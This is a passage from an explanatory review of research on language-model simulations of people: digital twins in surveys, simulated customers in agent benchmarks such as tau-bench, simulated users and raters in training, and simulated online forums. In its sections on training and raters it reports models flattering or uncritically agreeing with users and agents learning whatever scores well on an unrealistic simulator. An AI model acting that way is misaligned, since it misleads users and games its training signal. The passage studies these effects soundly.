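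Another distortion is hyper-rationality, which Toubia and colleagues had already observed. One of their classic experiments tests whether an arbitrary number sways people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10% of the participants knew the answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the twins, so there were almost no guesses for the number to influence. In another experiment, people choose whether to take a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those affected. About 45% of the participants refused it, compared with 4% of their twins. Trust in medicine may explain part of this gap, since the twins also judged a surgeon's decision more kindly than people did. The twins reproduced only about half of the effects in the 16 experiments. A company that tested a confusing form or a misleading price on such twins could easily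 conclude that it would not confuse or mislead anyone.

The remaining distortion is "representation bias", meaning that twins were less accurate for some groups, namely people with less education and lower incomes, people with strong political views, and people at either extreme of religious attendance. This may be partly because twins that keep to the middle of the scale will be closer to people who do the same, whatever the model knows about either group. It may also be partly because some groups answer less consistently than others. Park and colleagues found that their participants' own consistency over two weeks differed by 3.5 points between education groups and 3.9 points between income groups. The mega-study asked each question only once, so its results can't distinguish an inaccurate twin from a person whose answers change.

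The correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers also varied by subject. It was higher for personality, cooperation and people's dealings with technology, and particularly low for politics. It was also lower wherever one answer would make a person look good, because the twins tended to pick that answer. The twins' ratings of how creative an idea was did not correlate significantly with their humans' ratings.

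Experts may not be able to correct for these distortions by intuition. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both the participants and their twins. The actual effect fell within the experts' margin of error in all five experiments for the participants, but in only two for the twins.

### How much of a person a twin captures

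The correlation may be only 0.2 because people's answers change too much for anything to predict them, or because the twins are missing something stable. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to test which explanation is right.

The researchers split each answer into parts. Suppose the average answer to a question is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and one woman answers 85, which is 25 points above the average. If she would average 20 points above it if asked many times, then 20 points are stable and the other 5 are noise. The stable part also has two components. If she tends to answer questions about 5 points higher than other people do, the remaining 15 points are specific to her and this question. The researchers call the 5 points the "person signal" and the 15 points the "person-by-item signal".

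To score a twin, they subtract the average human answer from both the person's answer and the twin's, then square the correlation between the two deviations:

R² = [correlation(*z* − *m*, *ẑ* − *m*)]²,

where *z* is the person's answer, *ẑ* is the twin's and *m* is the human average for that question. Twins that all give the average answer get no credit on this measure.

In Twin-2K-500, 61.2% of the variation in people's deviations was stable over a median of four weeks, so noise accounts for well under half of it and can't explain why the twins did so poorly (R² of 5.3%). Of those 61.2 points, 54.8 were specific to particular questions and 6.4 came from a general tendency to answer high or low. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency and about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the latter.

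The researchers also compared simulated answers from four datasets with a baseline that predicts each person's answer by averaging everyone else's. One dataset contains GPT-3's answers from the study that introduced silicon samples, and another, SocSci210, is a collection of 210 social science experiments.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual variation explained (R²) |
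|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the twins in every comparison. In Twin-2K-500, it had a normalized accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 89.0% for the twins when the researchers recalculated their score. A normalized accuracy in the high eighties is therefore no evidence that a twin resembles a particular person. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 52 studies that used simulated respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six included the average answer as a baseline.

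Like Chen and colleagues' lookup table, this baseline has the advantage of drawing on real answers to the question. The R² figures are also slightly harsh because they penalize a model for misjudging a question's average. Without that penalty, the mega-study figure rises from 4.4% to 5.7%. Neither point changes the overall result much.

The small amount of individuality in the twins is real, though. When the researchers randomly reassigned the mega-study's twins to other participants 10,000 times, R² never rose above 0.04%.

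### Why longer descriptions helped so little

In the mega-study, R² was 0.1% with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full profile. The hundreds of extra answers in the full profile doubled R², but from a very low starting point. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that a profile helps only with questions related to what it records. We may learn a lot about someone from a personality test and logic puzzles but still not know whether she would share a particular news article. The Twin-2K-500 results fit this explanation. On ten questions about support for government policies, where knowing someone's party and ideology helps, the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation in people's deviations through the question-specific part. On the 29 questions outside that task, they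 recovered 0.4 points through that part. People's answers were about equally stable on both sets.

The model also seems to leave some of the profile information unused. The researchers trained ridge regression, a simple statistical model, on the same profiles and other participants' answers to each question. It explained 9.0% of the individual variation in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the twins. The regression had the advantage of training on how other people's profiles related to their answers, so the comparison shows only that the profiles contain more information than the twins used. Even 15.4% is far below the 61.2% of variation that is stable, so the profiles probably lacked most of the information needed to predict stable individual differences.

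Fine-tuning on human answers made the twins' answers more varied but did not make the twins more like the people they copied. In the mega-study, it increased the typical spread of their answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the question-specific variation they recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. A researcher who checked only for under-dispersion would have judged the fine-tuning a success.

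### What twins can add

A twin's advantage over conventional prediction is that it can answer a question nobody has been asked. Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost had the same profiles but also needed some participants' real answers to each new question. It needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and with 650 people its correlation was still below 0.29. With demographics alone, it never matched the full twins.

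This makes a correlation of 0.2 look better, but a set of twins still isn't equivalent to a survey of 180 people. XGBoost needed data from only about 75 people to match the twins' accuracy. Surveying 180 randomly chosen people would also give the population's average answer to within about 0.07 standard deviations (1/√180), about a fifth of the twins' typical error. The twins are more useful for ranking people by how much they will like an idea than for estimating how many people like it.

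The interview study gives the most favorable evidence for twins. Its interview-based twins beat guessing the most common answer by 10 points, and those that also had survey answers beat it by more than 13. The twins in the mega-study and Twin-2K-500 did worse than guessing the average answer. The information in the prompt probably explains much of this difference. When predicting a General Social Survey answer, the survey-based twins had the person's answers to the rest of that survey. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Length mattered less than content, since randomly cutting 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

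Park and colleagues also checked their 2026 twins for several of the mega-study's distortions. Using interviews and survey answers instead of demographics alone raised the twins' agreement with the people they copied from 61% to 73% and lowered their agreement with a generic simulation from 75% to 64%. The spread of the twins' answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. The correlation between their attitudes and their political ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, closer to the participants' 0.26. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer twins typically closed about half of the gap between the demographic twins and real people, but they did not reach the human level on any measure.

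In the five experiments, the twins with the most information still overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9. This was partly because the usual measure of an effect divides it by the spread of the answers, and the twins' answers varied too little. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who planned a study around such twins could recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

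In the economic games, where participants decided how much real money to keep or share, the extra information didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins built from the most information had an average error of 0.29. Using the average choice as the prediction for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between rounds. The twins' choices were also closer than people's to the ones that would earn the most money. An interview may record how generous someone thinks she is, which isn't always how generous she is with real money.

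Three of the study's researchers co-founded the simulation start-up Simile, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards. The revised paper is nonetheless fairly cautious in its claims. The researchers paid participants $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and they advise against that expense when, for example, an interview about fashion would be used to predict answers about exercise.

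## Simulated users in testing and training AI systems

Unlike the digital twins in these studies, which answered fixed questions, a simulated user has to keep up one side of a conversation, where each message affects what the other side does next. Developers need simulated users because many AI systems now work as agents, which ask for missing details, look things up and change records over many turns. Human testers are slow and expensive, and they behave differently each time, which makes it hard to test two versions of an agent under the same conditions. Developers also use simulated users to train agents that may still be too unreliable for the public.

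### One customer-service task

τ-bench ("tau-bench") is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one of the airline tasks, the customer wants to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.

The simulated customer starts with private instructions. In an invented example, she wants to fly on Friday in economy class with two bags, prefers the cheapest flight, and would like to pay with a gift card. The agent can't see these instructions. It has the airline's policies and tools for searching and changing the airline's database. The customer asks for a flight to Seattle. The agent asks for her account number and the date, searches, and offers two flights. She picks the cheaper one, and the agent asks how she wants to pay and makes the booking. The simulator is prompted to reveal information gradually and to invent nothing. Once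 it has achieved the goal in its instructions, it writes a marker that ends the conversation.

A program then scores the agent. The agent passes a task only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's messages included every fact the task required (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). An agent that books the right flight but charges the wrong card fails, even if the conversation was pleasant. The agent's success rate is the share of tasks it passes.

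The simulated customer's behavior affects this score, even though the score doesn't measure it. If the customer gives an account number, travel date and baggage details in the first message, the agent can pass without working out what to ask.

### The same tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, who played the customer in all 165 tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

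The simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Polite wording appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, and GPT-4o was more than twice as likely as people to suggest another approach.

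The exceptions were four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or other characters. The agent did worse with these models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues don't think this shows the models were realistic. They followed the instructions poorly, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap for newer models. Its agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three frontier models as customers, compared with 63.6% with people. But the agent was GPT-5.5, and the human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused the earlier conversations, part of the gap comes from using a better agent. Its comparison between simulators doesn't have this problem, and it shows how much the agent's success rate depends on the simulator. The same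 agent succeeded less than 50% of the time with two small models that had no special training as users.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people and models to rate the agent. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by more than half the length of the scale, and it was much more willing than people to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

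People's ratings also often differed from the automatic score. They rated 70.6% of the failed conversations as successful, and a third of the passed ones as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The score may still be right, because a customer can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has charged the wrong card. But τ-bench also contains some faulty tasks, and a single pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether the agent botched a booking or correctly refused one.

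### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into the User-Sim Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulator resembles real users. Four of its six parts concern behavior: communication style, how much information users share, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Each part averages several measures. If *M* is the simulator's rate on a measure and *H* is the human rate, then

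match = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For polite wording, GPT-4o's match is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48.

The fifth part measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. This average is the expected calibration error (ECE), and the part's score is 100 × (1 − ECE). The sixth part similarly scores the simulator's ratings by their average distance from people's. The index is the unweighted average of all six parts.

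| | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reactions | Success rates | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22.1 | 55.7 | 72.1 | 56.9 | 85.7 | 78.3 | 61.8 |

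DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, but an average like this can hide what a simulator does well. GPT-4o's style was far from people's, yet its success rates were almost as close to the human rates as one group of people's rates were to another's. A developer who only wants a success rate might reasonably choose GPT-4o over simulators with a higher index.

The index also can't show whether a simulator exhibits a behavior too often or too rarely. A simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of its messages would get the same score of 48 as GPT-4o. Anyone trying to fix a simulator therefore needs the underlying rates. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix GPT-5-mini with a persona prompt based on their findings. Some behaviors moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they used.

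The human participants who served as the standard were paid to play customers and had no real problem to solve, so they were probably more patient than real customers. If so, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### Which customers the simulator resembles

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. Across the shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two developers using different simulated customers could therefore report success rates about 9 percentage points apart for the same agent.

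The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person completed four tasks from a set of 18. The set had three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never passed in five attempts with a simulated customer to those it always passed. This selection set the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. Its average with Americans was 45.2%, and the two averages were close partly because errors at different levels canceled out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of five attempts.

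The method causes part of this mismatch. With only five attempts, an agent with a true success rate of 15% on a task will fail every time in about 44% of cases (0.85⁵). Rerunning the simulator would also have moved its results toward the middle.

That can't explain the differences between groups, because every group faced the same tasks and the same simulated results. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between the dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Much of the error for the Black speakers probably comes from the agent serving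 them less well, a problem the simulated customers didn't reveal.

The evidence about Indian English is weaker. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points both for Indian participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. But 40 people doing four tasks each provide only about 27 conversations per level of difficulty. Even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 7 points by chance in a sample that small. The agent's success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria didn't differ significantly from each other or from the American rates.

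Failures also appeared to have different causes when the customers were simulated. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. They blamed the agent alone in 49% of the simulated conversations and 24% of the human ones. In most of the human failures, the customer had misunderstood something, been ambiguous or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy and might never teach it to handle a confused customer.

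### Customers who can leave

Customers in τ-bench can't decide that they don't want a flight after all, but those in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) were free to lose interest. The study used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points and had a simulator write the parent's next message, given the parent's profile and everything said so far. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored only 0.09 higher than the real ones for parents who eventually paid, but 0.40 higher for those who didn't. The simulator made reluctant parents sound interested, though it didn't make them decide to buy. For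 example, where one parent had written "Busy", the simulation asked about the price. Non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones, and considering the offer in 21.9% of the real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. The error for non-buyers fell to 0.10, but the simulated buyers now showed too little enthusiasm, by 0.19. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, and that no prompt will fix it.

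This conclusion is doubtful. The simulator had no information about who would buy, but a parent's real next message gives some indication. Someone who writes "no need", for example, is less likely to buy later. Non-buyers' real messages will therefore be cooler, on average, than anyone could have predicted from the conversation so far, and buyers' messages will be warmer. Even a perfect simulator would seem too keen compared with non-buyers and too cool compared with buyers, as the instructed version did. Weighted by the real proportions of buyers and non-buyers, the instructed version's average error was about 0.02, compared with 0.31 for the original prompt. The original prompt clearly produced simulated parents who were too interested, but the simple instruction may have worked better than Chen believes.

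Simulated parents overstated real parents' interest most after a sales pitch, when they considered the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real parents. Chen warns that an agent trained on such customers would learn to push too hard. This is plausible, but the study didn't train an agent.

Simulators can also be slow to end conversations that don't involve sales. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that people wrote an average of 4.31 messages per conversation in *WildChat*, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, while simulators with a persona and a goal averaged 7.85.

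### Customers who argue

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that most of the models tested often contradicted the assistant when simulating users, which they would rarely do if they were simply too agreeable. Huang took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Five models then wrote the user's next message, and a judge model decided whether it pushed back, meaning that it disputed the assistant's answer or insisted on the user's position.

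| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, depending on the sample | 20–21% | 8–9% |
| GPT-6-luna | 27% | 27% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 34% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 7% |

Four of the five pushed back more than people did. GPT-6-luna also pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed. It seemed to respond to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with it, GPT-6-luna pushed back 16% of the time if a judge model considered the assistant's position correct and 58% of the time if not. Real users did so 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, the assistant accepted a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, while GPT-6-luna, playing that user, explained what was wrong with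 it.

Such a simulator is a poor test of whether an assistant will flatter a user by giving in when the user is wrong but keeps insisting, because GPT-6-luna mostly argues when the assistant is wrong.

The comparison includes only clear challenges and people who replied, and people were somewhat more likely to leave after being challenged. Models also produced the labels, and the one that judged correctness was from the same family as GPT-6-luna. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged correctness for a sample of challenges, GPT-6-luna still pushed back twice as often against incorrect challenges as against correct ones, but so did the real users.

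### Exaggeration and excess agreeableness

These errors have different sources. A τ-bench customer has a goal but hardly any personality, so her constant politeness is the model's usual manner, not an exaggeration of her description, and it makes all the customers alike. The interest shown by Chen's non-buyers is the same kind of error. Chen, like Phan and colleagues, connects it to the way companies train models to be helpful assistants.

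Exaggeration appears when the simulator has a description to act out. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played 530 real people in conversations with chatbots, using their demographics and what they had written about their values. An automated grader scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. The simulated users averaged 3.62 for repeating details from their own profiles, compared with 1.36 for the real people. The simulated users were also too agreeable, averaging 3.41 for flattering or uncritically agreeing with the chatbot, compared with 1.18 for the real people.

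Telling an overly agreeable simulator to be difficult can make it exaggerate, because models tend to overact such instructions. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this "Directive Amplification" and found that it varied greatly between models. The same instruction may make one model believably impatient and turn another into a caricature of an angry customer.

### Practice partners in reinforcement learning

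In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If it trains with a simulated user, it learns whatever works on that simulator. Before chatbots were based on large language models, *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) warned that dialogue systems tuned too closely to one simulator might work poorly with another simulator or with people.

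*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) tested this on real people. The researchers trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and changed only the simulated user each copy practiced with. The first was a larger Qwen model instructed to play a user. The second did the same but began with a real user's opening message. The third was given a short persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers. The fourth was the larger model fine-tuned on messages that real users had written in WildChat. Judge models scored each practice conversation.

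In the final test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns. The table also includes results from WildBench, in which AI judges compared the assistants on tasks taken from real conversations.

| Practice partner | Score with its own partner | Score with the fine-tuned partner | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, real people |
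|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model playing a user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| With a real opening message | 86.8 | 78.2 | 59.9% | not tested |
| With a persona | 83.8 | 80.3 | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 82.5 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The first assistant raised its score with its own practice partner from 68.5 to 88.5, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. The assistant that practiced with the fine-tuned model beat both, winning 57.3% of the time against the first. WildBench may favor this assistant because the benchmark and the fine-tuning data come from the same collection of conversations, but the trial with people doesn't give it that advantage.

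When Suh and colleagues used newer and larger models to play the persona-based simulated user, the assistant's results barely changed. But enlarging the fine-tuned simulated user from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's WildBench win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. Real messages made the most difference in open-ended work such as creative writing, and no detectable difference in math or programming, where an answer's quality depends less on the user.

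The experiment shows that practice with an unrealistic user can fail to improve an assistant, although the practice didn't make this one worse. It doesn't isolate exaggeration as the cause, because the fine-tuned partner was at once less cooperative, less tidy and more varied than the others. Personas even helped on WildBench. A partner who overacts impatience may be more useful than one who is always patient, because the assistant has to handle more kinds of behavior.

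Other results also support using varied simulated users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents that practiced on simulated users who left out information. The smaller agent later succeeded 84.1% of the time with users who left nothing out, about as often as an agent that had practiced on users who left nothing out (82.3%). However, the simulated users left out details according to a setting the researchers chose, and the agents never dealt with people whose messages were naturally incomplete.

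Phan and colleagues built their simulator, also called MIMESIS, from human conversations and trained it to show 13 difficult behaviors they had found in them, such as changing the requirements partway through and not answering the agent's questions. Agents that practiced on MIMESIS scored an average of 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents that practiced on GPT-5.5. The MIMESIS group also did better with all nine simulators used in the final test. But all nine were models, and doing better with models may not mean doing better with people. In Suh and colleagues' study, the first assistant also improved with every simulator, including the fine-tuned one, without becoming more popular with people.

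Some training with prompted simulators has carried over to real people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that tests with real people confirmed the gains of UserRL, a system that trains agents on simulated users in tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. The survey gives no figures for those tests, so they are hard to compare with the trial of 283 people.

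### Simulated people as raters

Companies also train models on preference ratings. People compare several answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they preferred. Simulated people could provide these ratings instead. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues' AlpacaFarm project compared training methods using ratings from other models, and the methods ranked in much the same order as they did with human ratings. But the simulated raters represented paid raters in general rather than particular people or groups.

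PRISM-X shows how much harder it is to simulate a particular person's preferences. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers for the project. Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to train two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a short numerical code for each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked with both versions, the original model, and a model whose prompt described the person, without knowing which was which.

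After seeing one answer from each version, people chose the personalized one 31.8% of the time, the one trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%. The trained versions kept their lead in longer conversations, but knowing the individual added little even with real ratings, as the personalized version scored only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale.

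The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. As a group, the simulated people ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones, but individually they were much worse at matching the people they represented.

| | Chose the person's favorite | Agreement with the person's full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 0 |
| Simulation that held its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
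| Simulation that read the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings and ranking | 68.8% | 0.57 |

In the second row, the simulation was at a slight disadvantage because it judged different conversations from the ones the person had. In the third row, it judged the person's own conversations and still missed their favorite most of the time. The order in which the models appeared also strongly affected its rankings. Simulations that held their own conversations ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in 7.2%, although the researchers had shuffled the order. People slightly favored the last model, ranking it best in 28.6% of trials.

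Kirk and colleagues didn't train a model on the simulated ratings, so we can only guess at the effect. The ratings could probably teach a model what most people like, but they would be a poor guide to what a minority wants, since the simulations mostly failed to identify who disagreed with the majority. If a developer always showed the answers in the same order, the model could also learn from the simulated users' bias toward the first answer, which has nothing to do with quality.

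The study did measure amplification from real people's ratings. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two trained models scored 0.50 higher than the others for flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 higher for acting like a friend. Participants preferred answers with more of both, even after the researchers controlled for length. The simulated people rewarded flattery about as much as the real ones did, and friendliness somewhat less. These data therefore give no reason to expect simulated raters to make a model more flattering than human raters do.

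Flattery didn't spiral upward in the simulated conversations either. When a real person became more flattering, the chatbot tended to become more flattering in its next reply, and the person responded in kind. When a simulated person did, the chatbot became slightly less flattering. Kirk and colleagues suggest that two poorly calibrated models could still drive each other to extremes, though their own measurements of flattery don't show this. Two copies of Claude did so in a test by Anthropic, drifting into mystical talk.

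### Persona-written text and model collapse

Developers can also use personas to write training text, including toxic posts for moderation filters. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024), Ge and colleagues used invented people to make a model write more varied math problems. A small model trained on about a million of these problems did well on a standard math test. This is evidence that personas can add variety, but the test doesn't measure whether they resemble real people.

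This matters more when the text is meant to teach a model how people think. The merchant simulator that Dahiya describes learned from real posts, but an AI system wrote the descriptions of the feelings behind them. Phan and colleagues instead used a collection in which people had reported their own reasons for each message. If AI-written descriptions of people's feelings are stereotyped, a simulator trained on them will learn the stereotype as if it were fact.

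The fear that such errors build up over generations comes largely from early work on "model collapse". In a 2024 *Nature* study, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text from its previous version. Rare content disappeared first, and the text eventually became repetitive and then meaningless. When they kept a tenth of the original human text in every round, the decline was much milder. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers usually add synthetic text to human text instead of replacing the human text, and that errors stopped growing under those conditions.

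These experiments measured the general quality of text, not how models portray social groups, but the mechanism is a clear risk for small groups. If 2% of a population belongs to a group and a model writes life stories for 100 people drawn at random from that population, there is a 13% chance that none of the stories is about a member (0.98¹⁰⁰). If that happens, a successor trained only on those stories cannot recover the group.

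Exaggeration could also compound, making a group more distinctive with each new model instead of making it disappear. In a hypothetical example, two groups really differ by 20 points on some question, and each new model shows a gap one and a half times as large as the one in its training data. The gap in later generations depends on how much of the training data comes from people.

| Training data after the first model | First model | Second | Third | Eventually |
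|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 30 points | 45 | 68 | 100, the maximum |
| Half human, half model | 30 points | 38 | 43 | 60 |
| Four-fifths human | 30 points | 33 | 34 | 34 |

In this example, human data stops the exaggeration from growing but doesn't remove it, because each new model still adds its own. The trials described here don't show whether real models behave this way. Suh, Phan and Kirk, each working with colleagues, studied only one round of training, and none used the resulting model to simulate people for the next round.

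Human data also can't correct an error that it contains. The ratings that made the PRISM-X models more flattering all came from real people.

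## Simulated communities and content moderation

Errors can also build up within a single simulation. A digital twin's mistake on a survey question affects only that answer, but when a simulated forum member writes something its real counterpart never would, the other members respond to it, and their responses shape the rest of the discussion.

### How a simulated community works

A few friendly testers behave differently from thousands of strangers, so designers of online forums often discover trolls only after launch. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimReddit, a tool that lets designers see a simulated busy forum earlier. A designer entered the forum's purpose, its rules and about ten sample members, such as a tennis fan or a struggling musician who trolls. GPT-3 then generated 1,000 similar members and wrote their posts. Each thread had about a 65% chance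 of getting another reply, which came from a new member half the time and otherwise from someone already in the thread. GPT-3 wrote each reply using the member's description, the forum's rules and the conversation so far.

The designer could then add a rule, such as "be kind", and generate the forum again, or insert a moderator's comment into a thread to see what might follow. In one of the paper's examples, a moderator scolds a troll, who apologizes in one version and dares the moderator to kick him out in another.

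To test whether the generated conversations were believable, the researchers recreated 50 Reddit communities that had started after GPT-3's release, using only each community's goals and rules. People who saw a real and a generated conversation side by side mistook the generated one for the real one 41% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Sixteen designers also tried the tool on their own ideas, and some found problems they hadn't considered, such as Russian trolls in a forum on international affairs. Park and colleagues didn't claim to predict what a real forum would do, but a plausible simulated troll can still remind a designer to write a rule about trolls.

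Newer simulations try to match a particular community. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) modeled the technology forum on Voat, a Reddit-like site whose users leaned toward the far right. Each agent had an age, an education level, a political leaning, interests and a tendency toward toxic language. An active agent received a feed of popular recent posts and a short menu of actions, which always included doing nothing and two random options, such as commenting or sharing a link. The prompt for a comment included up to three earlier items in the thread. The agents had no memory, but the platform stored the threads and each agent's interests and added what was relevant to the next prompt. New agents joined every day and inactive ones left.

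### Where the agents start

In a simulated debate, each round begins with whatever the agents believed at the end of the previous one. The July 2026 study *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* tests a single round. In the study, 391 people in the United Kingdom gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, then read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six models did the same while playing each participant, with a prompt that included the person's demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic and original position.

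Five of the six models showed no statistically significant lean in either direction. The models were less accurate for individuals, missing people's final positions by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. People often didn't change their minds, so a baseline that predicts no change would be hard to beat.

The models changed their positions more often than people did, but in smaller steps, and they usually gave too many neutral answers. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relationship to the rankings of the people they were simulating. The simulated participants largely agreed with each other about which comments were convincing, while the real participants didn't.

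The models did worse when they had to guess people's original positions from the rest of the persona. They guessed too few strong opinions, and all six models' final positions then differed significantly from people's. Removing demographics and personality from the prompt made no consistent difference in the three models tested. These results are a problem for simulated debates, which often give agents random starting opinions and detailed demographic profiles.

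The researchers didn't run a debate over many rounds, so they infer the risk of simulation drift from the difference between real and guessed starting positions. A small error could grow from one round to the next. In an invented example where every round moves each agent 10% closer to neutral than it should, hardly anyone would notice the error after one round, but after ten the agents' opinions would be only 35% as far from neutral as they should be (0.9¹⁰).

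### Deliberation with the other side

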